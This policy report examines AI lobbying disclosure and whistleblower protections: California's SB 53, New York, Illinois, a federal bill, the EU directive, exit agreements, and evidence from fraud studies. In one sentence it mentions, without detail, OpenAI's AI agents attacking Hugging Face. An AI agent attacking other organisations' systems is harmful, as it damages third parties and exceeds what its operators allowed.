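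Lobbyists may respond to stricter rules by leaving the register. After Congress tightened the lobbying rules in 2007, the number of registered lobbyists fell. The Center for Responsive Politics later found that 46% of people who had lobbied in 2011 but reported no activity in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Some had probably changed jobs within the organisation, but others may have been doing similar work just below the reporting threshold.

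Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October 2026, after heavy spending in the primaries. Campaign-finance observers thought the groups had realised how unpopular the industry had become. Public records helped journalists and opponents make the money an issue, and Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But anger about data centres and jobs was growing at the same time, so disclosure may have had little to do with the pullback. The groups also had money left over, which they can spend later or through less visible channels.

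None of this research tests whether a company asks for different amendments when it knows the public will read them. States could find out by introducing position and text disclosure at different times, so researchers could compare them as economists compared the states that adopted fracking rules. This would put nobody in danger, unlike a trial of publishing safeguards or capability scores.

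## Whistleblower protections: statutes, cases and surveys

Some employees can see omissions in their company's system cards and lobbying forms that outside readers can't. When OpenAI first described its agents' attack on Hugging Face, for example, it didn't mention earlier warnings that its staff had seen. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said he had long worried that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators, researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Whistleblower laws are meant to narrow that gap by stopping companies from punishing insiders who report a problem.

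### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

Most US whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report illegal conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or a manager, but not one who reports a danger that involves no violation. A developer may break no law by rushing its tests or training a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

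In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted by LawAI).

California's SB 53 extends whistleblower protection in two ways. It makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published safety framework, so any employee can report a violation under the general whistleblower law. It also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. If the framework is vaguely worded, however, an employee can be left with no clear violation to report under the first protection.

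### What SB 53 protects

The right to report a danger that breaks no law belongs only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions on FindLaw. It is not yet clear how many people that includes. These definitions count the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if it causes only property loss, while the act's separate definition for incident reports does not. LawAI argues that anyone working on information security might therefore qualify. On a narrow reading, only the team that handles catastrophic risks would. A court may have to decide, and until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report.

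A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The act's high threshold for catastrophic risk also applies here, and LawAI observes that, on a literal reading, a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't be enough.

The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, isn't on the list for warnings about dangers that break no law. Journalists and outside evaluators clearly don't count as a "federal authority", and it is unclear whether a member of Congress does.

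Large developers must also run an internal reporting channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with its directors and officers, except those accused in the report. These rules will make it harder for managers to suppress a warning. But the act doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify whoever made an anonymous report, which may be easy in a small safety team.

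If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Suppose a developer fires a researcher after she reports a danger. According to the text of the act on FindLaw, she must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether firing her would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

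The rules on proof are strong, but the financial penalties are weak. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that the act doesn't specify back pay or compensation and lets companies force disputes into private arbitration, although whistleblowers can still use remedies in other California laws.

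### The dispute over late amendments

An earlier text of SB 53 protected any "employee" who reported a "critical risk", according to the California Legislature. At one stage the bill also covered contractors and board members. Lawmakers narrowed the protections in early September 2025, just before the bill passed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to predict how much damage a risk would cause.

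The wording of the act doesn't support the newspaper's further claim that most employees would have protection only after someone had been hurt. A covered employee may report a danger that lies entirely in the future, and needs reasonable belief rather than proof. The definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, but it determines who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report. Rosenberg's criticism still has merit, because an engineer without legal training may not know whether a worrying test result means a risk of 50 deaths or five.

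Encode's Sunny Gandhi defended the narrower coverage as a compromise, arguing that if too many people could claim protection, more might use it unfairly against their employers, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Senator Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protected reports about practices that might be lawful.

Wiener's claim is true of California's general law but not of whistleblower law as a whole. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards. Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but excluding contractors is a crude way to address it. A contractor who sends a document to the attorney general creates the same risk of a leak as an employee who sends it. Limiting who may receive the document would protect the secret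 while still letting both employees and contractors report.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York dropped the whistleblower clause from its RAISE Act and relies on its general whistleblower law instead. This may protect insiders better than copying the clause in California's SB 53 would have. New York's law covers contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" with no minimum number of deaths. But it doesn't require AI companies to provide the anonymous channel or regular reports to directors that SB 53 does.

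Illinois copied California's clause almost word for word but added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. The act's fines of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations, don't apply to retaliation. The act itself creates no new right to sue, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says that it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. Because of a drafting error, the act exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, although the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably correct this, but an employee might not want to rely on that.

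A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that it went to the Senate's health and labour committee that month. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's defence bill with a Senate committee's version, so the amendment had not become law by then.

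The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to a suitable manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain first to the Labor Department and could go to federal court after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies couldn't force these disputes into arbitration.

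*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but identifies several gaps. A whistleblower who reports a danger would also have to show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill wouldn't protect reports of broken state laws, although the main duties to follow a safety framework are in state law. It also leaves out evaluators whose organisations test a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer. It doesn't mention visas, although a foreign researcher who loses a job may have to leave the country.

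### The EU's protections and reporting channel

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, former workers, trainees, contractors, suppliers' staff and shareholders who report breaches, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. If a company acts against someone who reported a breach, it must prove that it did so for another reason.

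Insiders can report to an authority without telling their employer first. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted channel for these reports, which can be anonymous and in any official EU language. For the channel's first eight months, the directive generally didn't protect people who used it to report a breach of the AI Act.

The directive also protects whistleblowers who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, usually within three months. Whistleblowers can go public immediately if they have good reason to think that the public is in imminent danger, that an authority would ignore their report, or that reporting to it would lead to retaliation.

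The EU's whistleblower directive requires a breach of EU law, which includes conduct that defeats a law's purpose, so it doesn't cover dangers that involve no such breach. It also works through each member state's employment and whistleblower laws. Most frontier developers are American, and an engineer in San Francisco can report to EU authorities but will struggle to use European law to get their job back.

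### A contractor who sees a skipped test

Suppose Maya, a freelance tester, works for a large AI developer. In its published framework, the company promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons before every release. Maya learns that the company has released a model without running the test. Each row of the table assumes that she works where the law in that row applies.

| Law | Report to a manager | Report to a regulator | Report to a journalist |
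|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53 and the general law) | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Illinois (SB 315, from 2027) | Not protected by this act | Not protected by this act | Not protected |
| New York (general law) | Protected | Protected, usually after trying to alert the company | Not protected |
| Federal bill (not enacted) | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a serious danger and the company failed to respond properly | Same condition | Not protected |
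| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected if the skipped test breaches the AI Act | Same condition | Protected only in the circumstances described above |

Whether California law protects Maya depends entirely on her contract. If the company had hired her as an employee, she could safely report the broken promise to a manager or the attorney general, whatever her role. A developer can therefore reduce the number of protected witnesses by using contractors for its testing. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees, but they would take a large risk by relying on that when they report.

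None of the US laws or bills in the table protects Maya if she goes to a journalist, even after officials have ignored her. Yet AI companies have often responded faster to public attention than to regulators. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or would be pointless, or when the danger is serious and imminent, much as EU law does.

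### Exit agreements and dismissals

Companies can use exit agreements to silence former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Senate hearing that employees who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity.

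The *Right to Warn* letter followed a few weeks later. Its signatories asked companies to drop such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to accept that employees might go public if those routes failed. SB 53 has since partly met the second request. It also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but according to the San Francisco Public Press it doesn't mention taking back equity.

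The later cases involve people who lost their jobs, and the reasons are harder to establish.

| Date | What happened | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns | OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies |
| June 2026 | Former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company, claiming it fired him for trying to put safeguards on its chatbot, Grok | A lawsuit gives one side's account |
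| October 2026 | OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who warned that this could discourage others from raising concerns | Whether their concerns led to the dismissals |

Sayidali and colleagues describe the January case and argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation sends a message to the remaining staff. They are probably right, but because retaliation is hard to prove, these cases can't show how common it is. A company may also have a good, unrelated reason to dismiss someone who raised a concern. SB 53's rule on proof helps here because it requires the company, which holds the personnel records, to produce convincing evidence of its reason.

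The rule would help only with certain complaints. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that Kim had raised concerns about discriminatory bias as well as safety. Bias isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so a complaint about it would need to involve some other violation of law to be protected. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three researchers said their dismissals could also deter staff from working with independent experts. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to such experts, even though companies rely on them to check the companies' safety claims.

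Some insiders resign so that they can speak publicly. In September 2026, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, which went viral, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Resigning lets people speak more freely about their general fears, but it ends their access to new information, and confidentiality agreements may still stop them from sharing the details outsiders would need to check a warning.

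### Whether employees know and trust their channels

There is little good public survey evidence on whether frontier AI employees know about their reporting channels or trust them. The companies control the staff lists that researchers would need to draw a random sample, and employees who fear retaliation are among the least likely to answer. Even a random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a survey of 100 volunteers could be much further off.

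Surveys of the wider workforce give a rough idea of how often AI staff might report misconduct and face retaliation. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey* of 2013 questioned 6,420 US employees. About 41% had seen misconduct in the previous year, and 63% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 21% said they had suffered retaliation. These figures are self-reported, and most of the misconduct was far less serious than a hidden AI danger. AI staff may also be more willing to speak up because other companies compete to hire them, or less willing because so much of their pay is in shares.

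SB 53 should at least make employees more aware of their rights, since developers must either post notices of those rights and keep remote staff informed or get covered employees to acknowledge a written notice every year. But notices may not make employees trust the internal reporting channel. California could commission an anonymous survey asking employees whether they know who receives internal reports, whether they would use the channel, and what happened to colleagues who did. A company with no reports could then learn whether its staff had no concerns or were afraid to raise them.

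Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage whistleblowing even when courts wouldn't enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore treats an agreement that impedes reports to it as a violation in its own right. One such case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill gives a regulator comparable power to penalise AI companies.

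### Evidence from finance

The best evidence on whether insiders catch what official monitors miss comes from finance. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also revealed more than the SEC. No single group revealed most of the cases, which is a reason to have both whistleblowers and audits.

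In 82% of the cases where the employee whistleblower's name was known, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed after speaking up. The study covers only frauds that were discovered, so it can't show how many employees saw fraud and stayed silent.

Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such fraud is common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto,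 a law firm that represents whistleblowers, attributes about 70% of the civil fraud money the government recovered from 1987 to 2023 to whistleblowers' tips. That figure doesn't show how much the government would have recovered without the tips.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied False Claims Act cases and found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and to a larger share that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. This is evidence against the worry that rewards attract weak claims, since an influx of weak claims would have lowered that share.

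Rewards would be harder to design for AI safety. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. Even if California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the whistleblower would get $300,000, far less than the roughly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. Paying a percentage could also reward insiders more for waiting until the company has clearly broken the law than for giving a warning that prevents a disaster, because such a warning may lead to no penalty.

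Protecting employees' income may suit AI better. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace-safety complaints after states increased unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. The nearest equivalent for AI staff would be help with legal costs and a rule that expressly treats taking back equity as retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence in the federal bill would settle whether taking back equity counts as retaliation.

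### Dangerous secrets in a whistleblower's report

A whistleblower could do serious harm by publishing a working attack method, the design of a company's security or a valuable training technique. But most reports of misconduct don't need such material. Maya could send officials the promise in the framework, the release date and evidence that nobody ran the test, without including any biological questions or answers. The risk is higher when the reported danger is technical, for example if an engineer has to demonstrate that a safeguard fails.

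The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity covers any individual, including Maya, even though California's whistleblower laws leave her out. It would protect her from trade-secret liability for such a report to the attorney general, but it wouldn't stop the company from ending her contract.

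Like ordinary whistleblower law, the immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation. SB 53 may protect an engineer from dismissal for giving officials secret evidence of a lawful but catastrophic danger, but the engineer may still be unsure about liability for disclosing trade secrets. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. The extension wouldn't protect anyone who gave the material to a competitor or put it online.

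Officials also need a safe way to receive the material. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general's reporting channel to be anonymous or confidential, although the act exempts employees' reports from public records requests. US intelligence staff who want to report a problem involving classified information can go to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. A similar system for AI could designate a small group of cleared officials with technical training and secure storage, and let them pass a safe summary to other agencies.

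Those officials would need the power to act on what they learned. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company creates a danger without breaking the law. An employee could follow every rule and convince the right official, and the company could still continue. Protecting public disclosure as a last resort would put pressure on both the company and the official. The law could protect only disclosure of the danger's existence and seriousness, not the details someone would need to exploit it.
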